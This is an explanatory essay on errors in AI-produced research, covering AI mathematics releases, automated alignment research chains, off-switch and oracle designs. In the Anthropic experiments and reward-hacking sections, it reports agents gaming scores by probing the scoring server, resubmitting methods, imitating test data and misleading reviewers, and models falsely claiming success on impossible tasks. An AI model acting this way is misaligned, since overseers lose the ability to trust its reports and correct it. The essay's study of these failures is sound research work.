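Mathematics should be the easiest science to check, because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. AI systems have also improved quickly at it. *Gödel Test* (Feldman and Karbasi, September 2025) tested GPT-5 on five simple but unsolved conjectures in combinatorial optimisation, with one or two relevant papers supplied for each. The model nearly solved three, and in one of these it refuted the conjecture the researchers had in mind. It failed on a fourth, which required combining results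 from two papers. On the fifth it proposed the algorithm they expected but got the analysis wrong, so a reader who checked only the algorithm would have missed the failure.

By June 2026, at least one of four AI systems had essentially solved six or seven of ten research problems in a test called First Proof, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026). The systems also produced "copious amounts of garbage", which experts had to sort from the good answers.

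On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. An unreleased model did most of the work. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Such a proof guarantees that the theorem it states is true, but not that the accompanying manuscript is correct.

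The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that one sign error had broken an argument in the first and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* lists faults in their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. As with the Chinese ship, accounts differ on who caught the error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

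The withdrawal rate of three in 722, or 0.4 per cent, reflects only the errors people had found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. Some of the papers are also so badly written that experts cannot follow them, which slows checking.

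How OpenAI chose the manuscripts makes the hidden rate harder to guess. It posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published what it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model truly solves 350 problems, and that for 2 per cent of the other 3,650 it writes a false proof that the company's checks miss. Then 73 of the 423 published results, or 17 per cent, would be false. This resembles the optimizer's curse, since selecting for success also selects for errors that look like success.

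Closer audits give mixed results. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, reviewed 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced on 1 August, and found no confirmed serious error still standing in a main result. They didn't reconstruct all ten proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived. In a separate case, OSVerify found an error in an early draft of a proof after twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had found none. These are the tool's own case studies, which probably feature its successes.

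Human mathematicians also make mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the field's most respected journals into Lean and used AI systems to audit the translations. In seven cases the theorem was false as stated because the paper lacked an assumption, mostly a trivial one. In eleven others the audit found mistakes in the translation itself. These results show that the number of errors found depends on how carefully someone checks. They don't show that AI mathematics is as reliable as the *Annals*, because a missing trivial assumption is much less serious than a broken proof.

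### When science corrects itself too late

Defenders of rapid AI research can reply that science has always produced errors and removes them through replication. There is evidence for this. The sign error lasted a day in public, and in the audit of the *Annals* papers, AI systems found faults that human readers had missed. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007), Smith and Winkler replaced their own figures, which came from a faulty simulation, and their conclusions held.

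Yet this process works unevenly. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, as Kirgis and colleagues recall. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. Replication requires someone to repeat the work, but journals prefer new and positive findings. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an argument that AI systems trained on the published literature will adopt this bias, propose hypotheses that fit it and add more papers of the same kind. A researcher who relies on the same literature to replicate a result may then share the mistaken assumption behind it.

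Even reliable correction can come too late, because people must notice the flaw, agree that it is real and withdraw the product before the harm is large or permanent. A false theorem usually does little damage before someone finds the error, unless others build on it. Chemists warned about chlorofluorocarbons in 1974, but the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that began to phase them out, was not agreed until 1987, and the gases already released stay in the air for decades.

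AI can shorten some of these delays, for example by rereading a proof or rerunning a program within hours, but it cannot make a side effect that takes five years to develop appear any sooner. Suppose a new treatment used to take ten years to get from discovery to general use, with patients in trials for most of that time. A five-year side effect would often have shown up before most people received the treatment. If AI cuts the ten years to two, the same side effect appears three years after general use begins, even if the AI makes no more errors than the scientists it assists.

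A regulator can let adoption grow in stages, which keeps some of the time saved, and follow the earliest users for longer than the slowest harm it considers plausible would take to appear. It can also keep some regions or groups on the old method as a comparison and a fallback. These measures make some people wait for treatments that would have helped them. The delay is easiest to justify for products that nobody could recall, such as an organism that reproduces in the wild.

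## Judging the danger in AI research on how to make later AI safe

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. AI companies already use their own models for part of this work, and some researchers hope that AI will eventually do most of it. A wrong result in this field may be harder to correct than one about a drug, because a regulator can withdraw a harmful drug, while a powerful AI system wrongly declared safe may resist withdrawal.

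Honest error can therefore lead to power-seeking. The AI system that does the research may have no hidden aims, yet its mistake could lead people to release a later system that does. The damage would then come from a system pursuing its own aims, and not only from people acting on bad advice, as it does when the advice is about a war or a medicine.

### How each AI generation would vouch for the next

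Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have examined the plan most often proposed for automating this work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe it as a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. The developer must first have good evidence that the earliest one, Agent 0, is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. Then the work proceeds in a loop:

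1. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on how to align Agent 1.
2. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, given all the evidence.
3. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1.
4. Agent 1 helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more intelligent than people.

The plan relies on small steps in capability. If Agent 1 is only slightly more capable than Agent 0, Agent 0 may be able to do the extra safety research that Agent 1 requires. The plan is attractive because human researchers are few and slow, and AI may speed up the development of more powerful AI whether or not it speeds up safety work.

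At first, agents would run experiments, search for misbehaviour and monitor other models, while people chose the goals and decided whether the evidence was good enough. Later, the agents would invent the methods and measurements and write much of the safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at that stage to that of a funding body reading the results of a research grant. The developer would then depend on AI advice as much as a health ministry does when it asks a chatbot for a vaccination plan.

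Bowkis and colleagues worry about a convincing assessment with an error that nobody has noticed, which leaves the developer wrongly confident that the next agent is safe. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 could be secretly scheming and sabotage the work, or nobody could find a way to align the next agent and everyone would know it.

### Why reviewers could miss the errors

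Some research tasks are crisp, meaning they have clear criteria for success. A computer can check a formal proof, and a program either runs or it doesn't. Other tasks are fuzzy, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether they were done well. People still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, which they call hard to supervise.

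Alignment research has many such tasks because researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. They cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Instead, they use tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, or experiments on a small model deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about a more capable system in real use. Researchers who only want to make AI more capable rarely face this problem to the same degree, since they can usually test the new model on the tasks they want it to do.

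As with other AI advisors, training on human ratings can favour errors that look convincing. Suppose agents write 1,000 papers, 200 of which contain a serious flaw, and reviewers notice the flaw in 150 of them. They reject those 150, and about 6 per cent of the papers they accept are wrong. The developer then trains the agents on these verdicts until reviewers find no flaws in the next 1,000 papers and accept them all. If training removed the noticeable flaws and left the others, 5 per cent of the accepted papers are still wrong. If it instead turned a third of the noticeable flaws into ones that reviewers miss, and removed the rest, 10 per cent are wrong.

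Human scientists also write for approval, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger for AI, and they give further reasons why its errors may be harder to find:

- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the name, it may behave well because it knows that this is a test. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the same leak can occur where no reviewer would check.
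- **Arguments that people cannot follow.** A method for aligning a superintelligent system may depend on new concepts, or on patterns in amounts of data that no person could read. Reviewers could then not identify an error even if they had unlimited time.
- **Flawed measurements.** If an agent invents a way of measuring alignment and the measure has a hidden flaw, every later project that tries to improve the score inherits the flaw.

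The first of these reasons is weaker than the other two. A reviewer can overlook a familiar mistake because he would have made it himself, while an odd file name is obvious to anyone who opens the folder. Unfamiliar mistakes are dangerous mainly where nobody looks, and once someone finds one, a developer can add a check for it.

In most sciences, later work exposes errors that reviewers missed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. They gave up the idea after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. In alignment research, the experiment that would expose the most dangerous errors is deploying the misaligned system. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI agents doing this research have to do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time.

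Developers can train agents on tasks that resemble safety research but that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and then ask it to design a better test. But the training is only as good as the existing tests, and nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over without being able to judge the new test. The main alternative is to help people judge the research better, for instance by having AI systems debate each other, which has its own difficulties. Even if every paper is correct, a developer can go wrong in combining them, for example by treating ten papers that share a hidden assumption as ten independent pieces of evidence.

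Bowkis and colleagues argue about what could happen and give no probability for it. They accept that reviewers can still catch many of the errors current models make. Several of the experiments they propose would test their main claim. In one, a team would get an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would look for them with the help of AI.

### Ten assessments in a row

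Suppose each generation's assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being right, meaning that the agent it clears really is not scheming. If the assessments are independent, the chance that ten are all right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance that all ten are right, each would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of being right.

Independence is a strong assumption, but the multiplication is exact even without it if each factor is the chance that an assessment is right given that all the earlier ones were. It then matters whether that chance rises or falls along the chain.

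| Assumption | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| Each is right 95% of the time, independently | 60% |
| Each is right 95% of the time, but all ten are right or wrong together | 95% |
| Each is right 95% of the time, and no two are ever wrong in the same chain | 50% |
| An 80% chance of a sound method (each right 99% of the time) and a 20% chance of a poor one (each right 79% of the time) | 74% |
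| The first is right 95% of the time, and each later one is 1 percentage point less reliable | 37% |

Assuming that errors are independent is too pessimistic if the assessments share a method. In the fourth row, any single assessment still has a 95 per cent chance of being right before anyone knows whether its method is sound. But a method that has worked several times is probably sound, so each later assessment in the chain is more likely to be right. Clustered errors are bad for a developer who is combining evidence about one agent, but they make it more likely that a whole chain contains no error.

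The calculation also overstates the risk if people can catch mistakes in time. If they find half of the wrong assessments before any harm occurs, each step fails 2.5 per cent of the time, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds is about 78 per cent.

On the other hand, assuming independence and a constant 95 per cent is too optimistic if the work gets harder. More capable agents have more ways to misbehave, and people understand less of the research. A method can also stop working suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues mention gradient hacking, in which an AI manipulates its own training. If an agent learned to do this, every safety paper that assumed it was impossible would fail at once, however well its method had worked on earlier agents.

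The 60 per cent estimate of the chain's chances is probably too low for the first few generations, while people can still check most of the work, and probably too high for later ones. No experiment has measured the 95 per cent figure, so the table shows only how the result depends on the assumptions.

The plan's reliance on small steps is justified only if a step half the size is less than half as risky. If a developer replaces ten steps that each fail 5 per cent of the time with twenty that each fail 2.5 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through them all without a failure is still 60 per cent. If halving the size of a step cuts its failure rate to 1 per cent, the chance rises to 82 per cent.

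### Whether bad research is the likeliest path to catastrophe

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, had already made a stronger claim about such errors. In January 2025 he argued that the most likely path to catastrophe is plausible but wrong research, which he called "slop". He was criticising AI control, which is research on how to use AI systems safely even if they are scheming.

Wentworth divides the future into two stages. In the first, companies build AI of roughly human ability, which can greatly speed up research. In the second, they build superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody has solved the alignment problem by then. In his scenario, a company in the first stage asks its AI to solve the problem. The answer looks good, but the company's safety team has experience only with weaker systems, and nobody can test the answer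 on a superintelligence without risking disaster. The company believes it has a solution and builds superintelligence. Wentworth thought the estimates he often heard for successful scheming by early AI, 2 to 20 per cent, were sensible, but that most of the danger came from other failures, such as this one.

A commenter suggested that people could first test the AI on problems whose answers they can check. Wentworth replied that the same AI could make real breakthroughs in fields where checking is easy and still produce slop about alignment. Training rewards whatever evaluators prefer, and in fields where checking is hard, their preferences have predictable biases. Bowkis and colleagues later made a similar argument, but Wentworth also makes a claim about likelihood, which rests on his judgement.

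Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, worried that AI becomes convincing faster than it becomes truthful. When he asked 2024 models for mathematical proofs, he received arguments that looked right but assumed the conclusion in one of their steps, and he needed longer to find the flaw with newer models. AI has since become far better at mathematics, but his worry was not limited to mathematics. He suggested that researchers work on making AI reason more honestly, for example by getting it to recognise the limits of what it knows, and that they consider sharing the results with AI companies even if this also makes AI more capable.

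In the comments, Steven Byrnes objected to the whole framing, arguing that an AI that produces slop is just an AI that doesn't work very well. If its ideas about safety are plausible nonsense, its ideas about improving itself should be nonsense too, so it is hard to see how it would lead to superintelligence. He thought the real problem was that people can build a superintelligence by trial and error but cannot align one that way, so they will be able to build it before they can make it safe. If early AI fails to solve the alignment problem, he thought it would make little difference whether it gave a convincing wrong answer or said "I don't know", because somebody would build superintelligence anyway. He also expected that any method for removing slop would bring dangerous AI closer by about as much as it helped safety.

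Demski answered the first point by separating short-term from long-term effects. A company can quickly test whether a proposed improvement makes its AI better now, and discard it if it doesn't, but it cannot quickly test the improvement's later effects. The same AI can therefore make progress on capability while its safety work is wrong, because quick tests filter out only the bad ideas that fail in the short term.

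He largely accepted that his proposal depends on how companies respond to advice. If a company would stop when its own AI said it could not tell whether the next system was safe, then replacing a convincing wrong answer with "I don't know" could prevent the disaster. If the company would continue anyway, better advice would not change the outcome, and faster progress would leave less time. Experiments on AI models cannot settle this disagreement, because it is mainly about how companies behave.

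### Starting with the research that experiments can test

A more hopeful answer is to automate the research in a particular order. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that people are much better at judging some kinds of alignment research than others.

The easiest kind of safety research to judge has a number to improve, such as the rate at which a model flatters its users. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge because researchers must interpret the results, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. Carlsmith puts much of current alignment research in this group. It has an advantage over biology, because researchers can inspect every part of an AI model and repeat experiments as fast as their computers allow. Conceptual research is the hardest to judge, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it,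 as they do with philosophy or forecasts of the distant future. Carlsmith considers the human record in this kind of work fairly weak.

His plan is to automate the experimental work first and do a great deal of it, partly to find out how far anyone can trust AI on the conceptual work. For example:

- Researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who do not notice them, and measure which forms of AI assistance help those people to notice.
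- They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
- They could train a model on problems of difficulty 1, check how it does on difficulty 2, and use the result to predict its performance at difficulty 3, where nobody can check the answers.

Carlsmith also expects companies to invest in better ways of judging AI work, because they need them to sell AI for science and business. But he notes that if a flaw in ordinary AI research ruins a training run, the company can try again, while it may not get a second chance after a flaw in a safety argument. He also warns that companies may not leave enough time for the work.

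Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that somebody must eventually combine the experimental results into one judgement about risk, and that no experiment can fully check that judgement. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of this conceptual work themselves while building the first AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, although he allows that this might need major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues in effect reply to his third example, extrapolating from easier problems to harder ones. They argue that if nobody can judge performance on the hard task, only an understanding of how AI skills carry over could support the extrapolation, and researchers do not yet have that understanding.

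### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two experiments that show how much of the checkable part of safety research AI can already do. In both, teams of Claude agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings.

The first concerned weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale model of people supervising AI more intelligent than themselves. A weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if all the labels had been correct. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

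The 0.97 came from tests of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so part of the score may come from picking lucky results. On new subjects, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best method made results on code worse. In a trial on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, one of the leading methods brought no improvement distinguishable from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their own set-up was partly to blame, but they also say that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models.

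The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. In the coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others worked out correct answers by submitting their predictions to the scoring server twice, with the answer to one question changed, and seeing which version scored higher. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to prevent them, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

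In the second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Three to five public tests measured each kind. The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the misbehaviour. The best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

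Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven failures for which people proposed methods, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts while the people could not test their ideas. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six human researchers closed 20 per cent on average. But according to Anthropic, that method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

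Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results either. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, agents should find promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

Another trial resembled a single step in a process where each generation of AI helps to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging evidence that a weaker AI can help to align a stronger one. But the two models are close in capability, and the tests covered only those ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would survive further training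 on other tasks.

Both teams chose problems that a computer could score. Anthropic calls weak-to-strong supervision unusually well suited to automation and says that most alignment problems are less neat. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as one reason for their choice. Because the tests were fixed in advance, the results do not depend on a human judgement that might be wrong. The experiments therefore support the first half of Carlsmith's plan, which is to automate testable work. Neither team asked the agents to decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that a new system is safe.

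### Cheating and false reports of success

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent submitted the same method again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent, in its reasoning, called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts the agent wrote training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden method. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.

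An agent can do this without scheming as Bowkis and colleagues use the term, because they allow for isolated cheating that serves no lasting hidden goal. The true rate may also be higher than 2.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed which attempts were cheating, so it may have missed tricks that it would not recognise as cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

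How often AI models game the score depends heavily on the task. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 language models did so without being told to in 30.5 per cent of open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9 per cent of narrow ones.

The highest rates come from tasks that cannot be done. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 per cent of the time, according to the companies' own figures, cited by Bowkis and colleagues. Both models date from spring 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones. The figures also describe an extreme case, since most requests to a coding assistant can be fulfilled.

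In alignment research, though, nobody knows in advance which tasks are possible. An agent may be asked to make the next system safe when no method within its reach would work, and the useful answer would be that it failed. Suppose an agent completes every possible task and correctly reports success, but also claims success on 29 per cent of the impossible ones. If one task in ten is impossible, about 3 per cent of its claims of success are false. If half are impossible, 22 per cent are false, and if nine in ten are, 72 per cent are false. The agent is equally honest in all three cases, but its claims of success become much less reliable as more of the tasks are impossible.

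A developer can test AI agents' safety assessments before relying on them. It can train a model to misbehave in some hidden way, ask the agents to assess the model without telling them about the misbehavior, and count how often they declare it safe.

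## Testing whether limits on an AI's power would help

Developers restrict what AI systems can do, own, reach or resist mainly because they fear that a capable system with bad objectives could seek power. Most of these limits do nothing directly about the mistakes of an honest advisor that seeks no power, but a few catch errors as a side effect, and some can make errors more dangerous.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) notes that an AI agent might cause a disaster by mispredicting the results of its own actions, but he says his main concern is that people may describe the agent's goals inaccurately or incompletely. His emergency stop button, his interlock that halts an agent before it can rapidly improve itself, and his terminal through which people can revise its goals all address that second risk. None of the three would stop an advisor that has well-chosen goals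 but makes a wrong prediction.

### What each measure would have stopped

The table shows what each of six common measures blocks and whether it would have stopped a wrong answer that people believed and acted on.

| Measure | What it blocks | Would it have stopped the wrong answer? | Possible effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement to an isolated computer | Escape, hacking, self-copying | No. The answer leaves through the channel that operators keep open. | Leaves a person between answer and action |
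| Shutdown and acceptance of correction | Resistance to people who want to stop or change the system | No, unless somebody already suspects the answer | Prevents repeats once somebody finds the error |
| Caps on resources and permissions | Hoarding of money or computing power; action without approval | No, if the people who approve the action believe the answer | An approval step may reveal the error |
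| Training against long-term goals | Plans in which power gained now pays off later | No. A wrong forecast needs no plan. | May leave slow harms out of training |
| Tests for self-preservation | Release of systems that resist replacement | No. An honest advisor passes. | None directly |
| Monitoring for hostile acts | Attacks, theft, sabotage | No. Nothing hostile happens. | Logs may help investigators later |

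The false report about the Chinese ship illustrates these answers. The chatbot did not escape, resist anyone or gather resources. It could have given the analyst the same wrong answer from an isolated computer. Confining it would not have restrained the aircraft and armed personnel, whose commanders believed the report and used their own lawful authority.

Power-limiting measures apply to what an AI system does, but in this case people willingly do the harm themselves because they think the advice is right.

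Training against long-term goals could worsen an advisor's errors about delayed side effects. Power usually takes time to become useful, so a system whose training rewards only quick results has less reason to seek it. But if developers score an advisor only on what happens within a month, the training never corrects it for a side effect that appears after five years.

### A switch is only as good as the person holding it

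The standard mathematical model of shutdown shows why a working off switch may not help. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. The robot's goal is to serve the human, but it is unsure what the human wants. If the action might be good or bad, the robot does best by waiting, because the human is assumed to block only bad actions, so it has no reason to disable the switch.

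An AI advisor always waits for a human to decide, since its answers are only proposals. The benefit of waiting depends on what the human knows. In an invented example, 99 per cent of an advisor's proposals each bring a gain of 1, the other 1 per cent each bring a loss of 50, and the human never blocks a good proposal by mistake.

| Who holds the switch | Average result per proposal |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.49 |
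| A person who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones | 0.49 |
| A person who recognises half of the bad ones | 0.74 |
| A person who recognises all of the bad ones | 0.99 |

A person who cannot tell the proposals apart does best by allowing them all, because their average value is positive. The switch does not help that person, even though it works perfectly and the advisor never resists it.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a human and an AI each have information the other lacks. In one example, a user wants an AI assistant's help deleting some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only which version the deletion program suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program scores 0.

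| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best by allowing the program on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, which gives an average score of 1. The pair can reach 1.75 if the assistant runs the older kind of program without asking and waits only with the newer kind. So even an assistant that shares all of the user's aims can have a reason to bypass the switch.

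Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. An advisor offers this arrangement. If the assistant correctly reports which version the program suits, the user runs it only when the versions match, and the average rises to 2. If the assistant is honestly wrong about the program 10 per cent of the time, the user's best policy stays the same, but the average falls to 1.65 and the computer crashes about once in 40 attempts. In each crash, the user had a working switch but chose to run the program because the assistant's report was wrong.

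In the model, more information or communication never lowers the best average score, though it can make the assistant wait less often. How often an AI system defers to people is therefore a poor measure of how well the two decide together. The model also assumes that the user is perfectly rational and that giving feedback takes no time or effort, but real reviewers get tired and need time to check.

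An off switch is more useful after somebody discovers an error. Operators can then withdraw the advisor before more people ask it the same question, and if it accepts correction, its developers can fix the fault. But switching it off does not recall a treatment plan that 300 hospitals have already copied. To warn those hospitals, the operators need a record of who received the advice.

### Oracles that earn nothing from the answers people read

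Some designs limit an oracle's incentives as well as its actions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two ways to get useful answers from an oracle even if it is arbitrarily intelligent, earns its highest reward by escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead people to release it.

Their counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would ever read what it writes. The procedure works like this:

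1. The operators ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. In a small, randomly chosen fraction of cases, the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automatic checker waits for the real result, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. In all other cases, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read its answer.

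The oracle's reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the true value, o is the answer, S scores accuracy, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. One suitable rule is S = −(F − o)². Its average penalty is the variance of F plus the squared distance between o and the average of F, so the oracle does best by answering with that average. Because only erased answers are scored, the best answer is the average F would have if nobody read the answer, and the oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers.

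The design also removes any reward for self-fulfilling forecasts, as *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows with causal diagrams. The actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle gains nothing by changing it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the oracle publishes a prediction of 6. An ordinary oracle that learned from published predictions could instead settle on 10.5, which would come true because 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. Publishing that prediction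 would raise the company's profit by three quarters.

The counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on answers people read. By the formula, even a perfectly trained oracle would underestimate the real profits by 3.75 on average, because it predicts what profits would be if no one read its advice.

This difference can help in a crisis. In the earlier example of a nervous neighbour, the risk of attack was 5 per cent if the government stayed put and 40 per cent if it mobilised. A counterfactual oracle would give a risk of 5 per cent if the government would have stayed put without a forecast. But if the government would have mobilised, the oracle would give 40 per cent, and officials might wrongly take this as a reason to mobilise.

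None of this protects readers from an oracle that gets the answer wrong, because rewarding accuracy does not guarantee it. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the answers people read can be no more reliable than the checks on the answers that are erased unread. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody must test that treatment when the oracle's answer is erased. If the checker measures patients' health after one year, the oracle can earn the full reward for a drug that harms them in the fifth year.

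The oracle also learns only from erased answers, which are rare by design. If the system erases 1 per cent of answers, the oracle learns from about 100 of every 10,000 routine questions. A ministry that asks 20 grave questions a year would wait five years on average for the oracle to learn from one of them.

An erasure also leaves the ministry without that answer, and the ministry must not put the same question to a second oracle. If it did, the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer, which would defeat the purpose of the design.

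### Oracles that choose from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle can give only answers from a list its operators have approved, such as "yes" and "no". The operators leave out anything that might persuade someone to release the oracle. They can also estimate how long a dangerous message would have to be and allow only shorter answers.

Operators must reward the oracle for each answer separately. Otherwise it could give a series of harmless answers that add up to a dangerous message. Splitting a question between oracles creates the same problem. For example, choosing among 1,024 possible answers takes ten bits. Operators who trust only messages of up to five bits might ask two oracles for five bits each, but the two halves could together form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the split only if the operators can check the first half before they ask for the second.

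Limiting an AI to short answers is a reasonable defence against manipulation, but a short answer can still be wrong. "Is the ship carrying parts for nuclear weapons?" is a yes-or-no question, and a false "yes" could have sent up the same aircraft. A one-word answer is also harder to check. An officer who reads only "yes" has to investigate the whole cargo instead of looking up the item in the manifest that aroused suspicion.

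People read every answer from this kind of oracle, so its forecasts can still come true because it made them. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the best after people hear it. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

Operators can adapt the design to guard against honest error by changing which answers the list includes. Armstrong and O'Rourke exclude answers that could lead to the oracle's release. A hospital could instead exclude any answer that would be disastrous if it were wrong, for example by letting the advisor choose only among five licensed antibiotics that are all acceptable for the patient. The advisor's worst possible mistake is then to choose the worst of the five, though the best treatment may not be on the list. For some questions no safe list exists. For example, a false "yes"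 and a false "no" about a nuclear cargo could both be disastrous.

One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples also checks the quality of the advice. A funder asks the oracle which research project is most likely to succeed, then funds both that project and another chosen at random from the list. The oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice turns out. The funder also learns whether the advice beats chance. Worthless advice should win about half of the comparisons, and would win ten out of ten only about once in a thousand times. However, Armstrong and O'Rourke let the funder judge the results entirely subjectively, so a project that only looks successful could still win.

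### How limits on power can catch errors by accident

Limits on an AI's power can give some protection against honest error. The chatbot in the ship case could not send aircraft. Its answer had to pass through an analyst, a formal report and a planning process, and somebody looked again before the boarding began. An AI system with authority to order the interception might have left no time for that. People often defend a rule that AI may not give military orders as a precaution against a hostile machine, but the rule also gives them time to notice an honest mistake.

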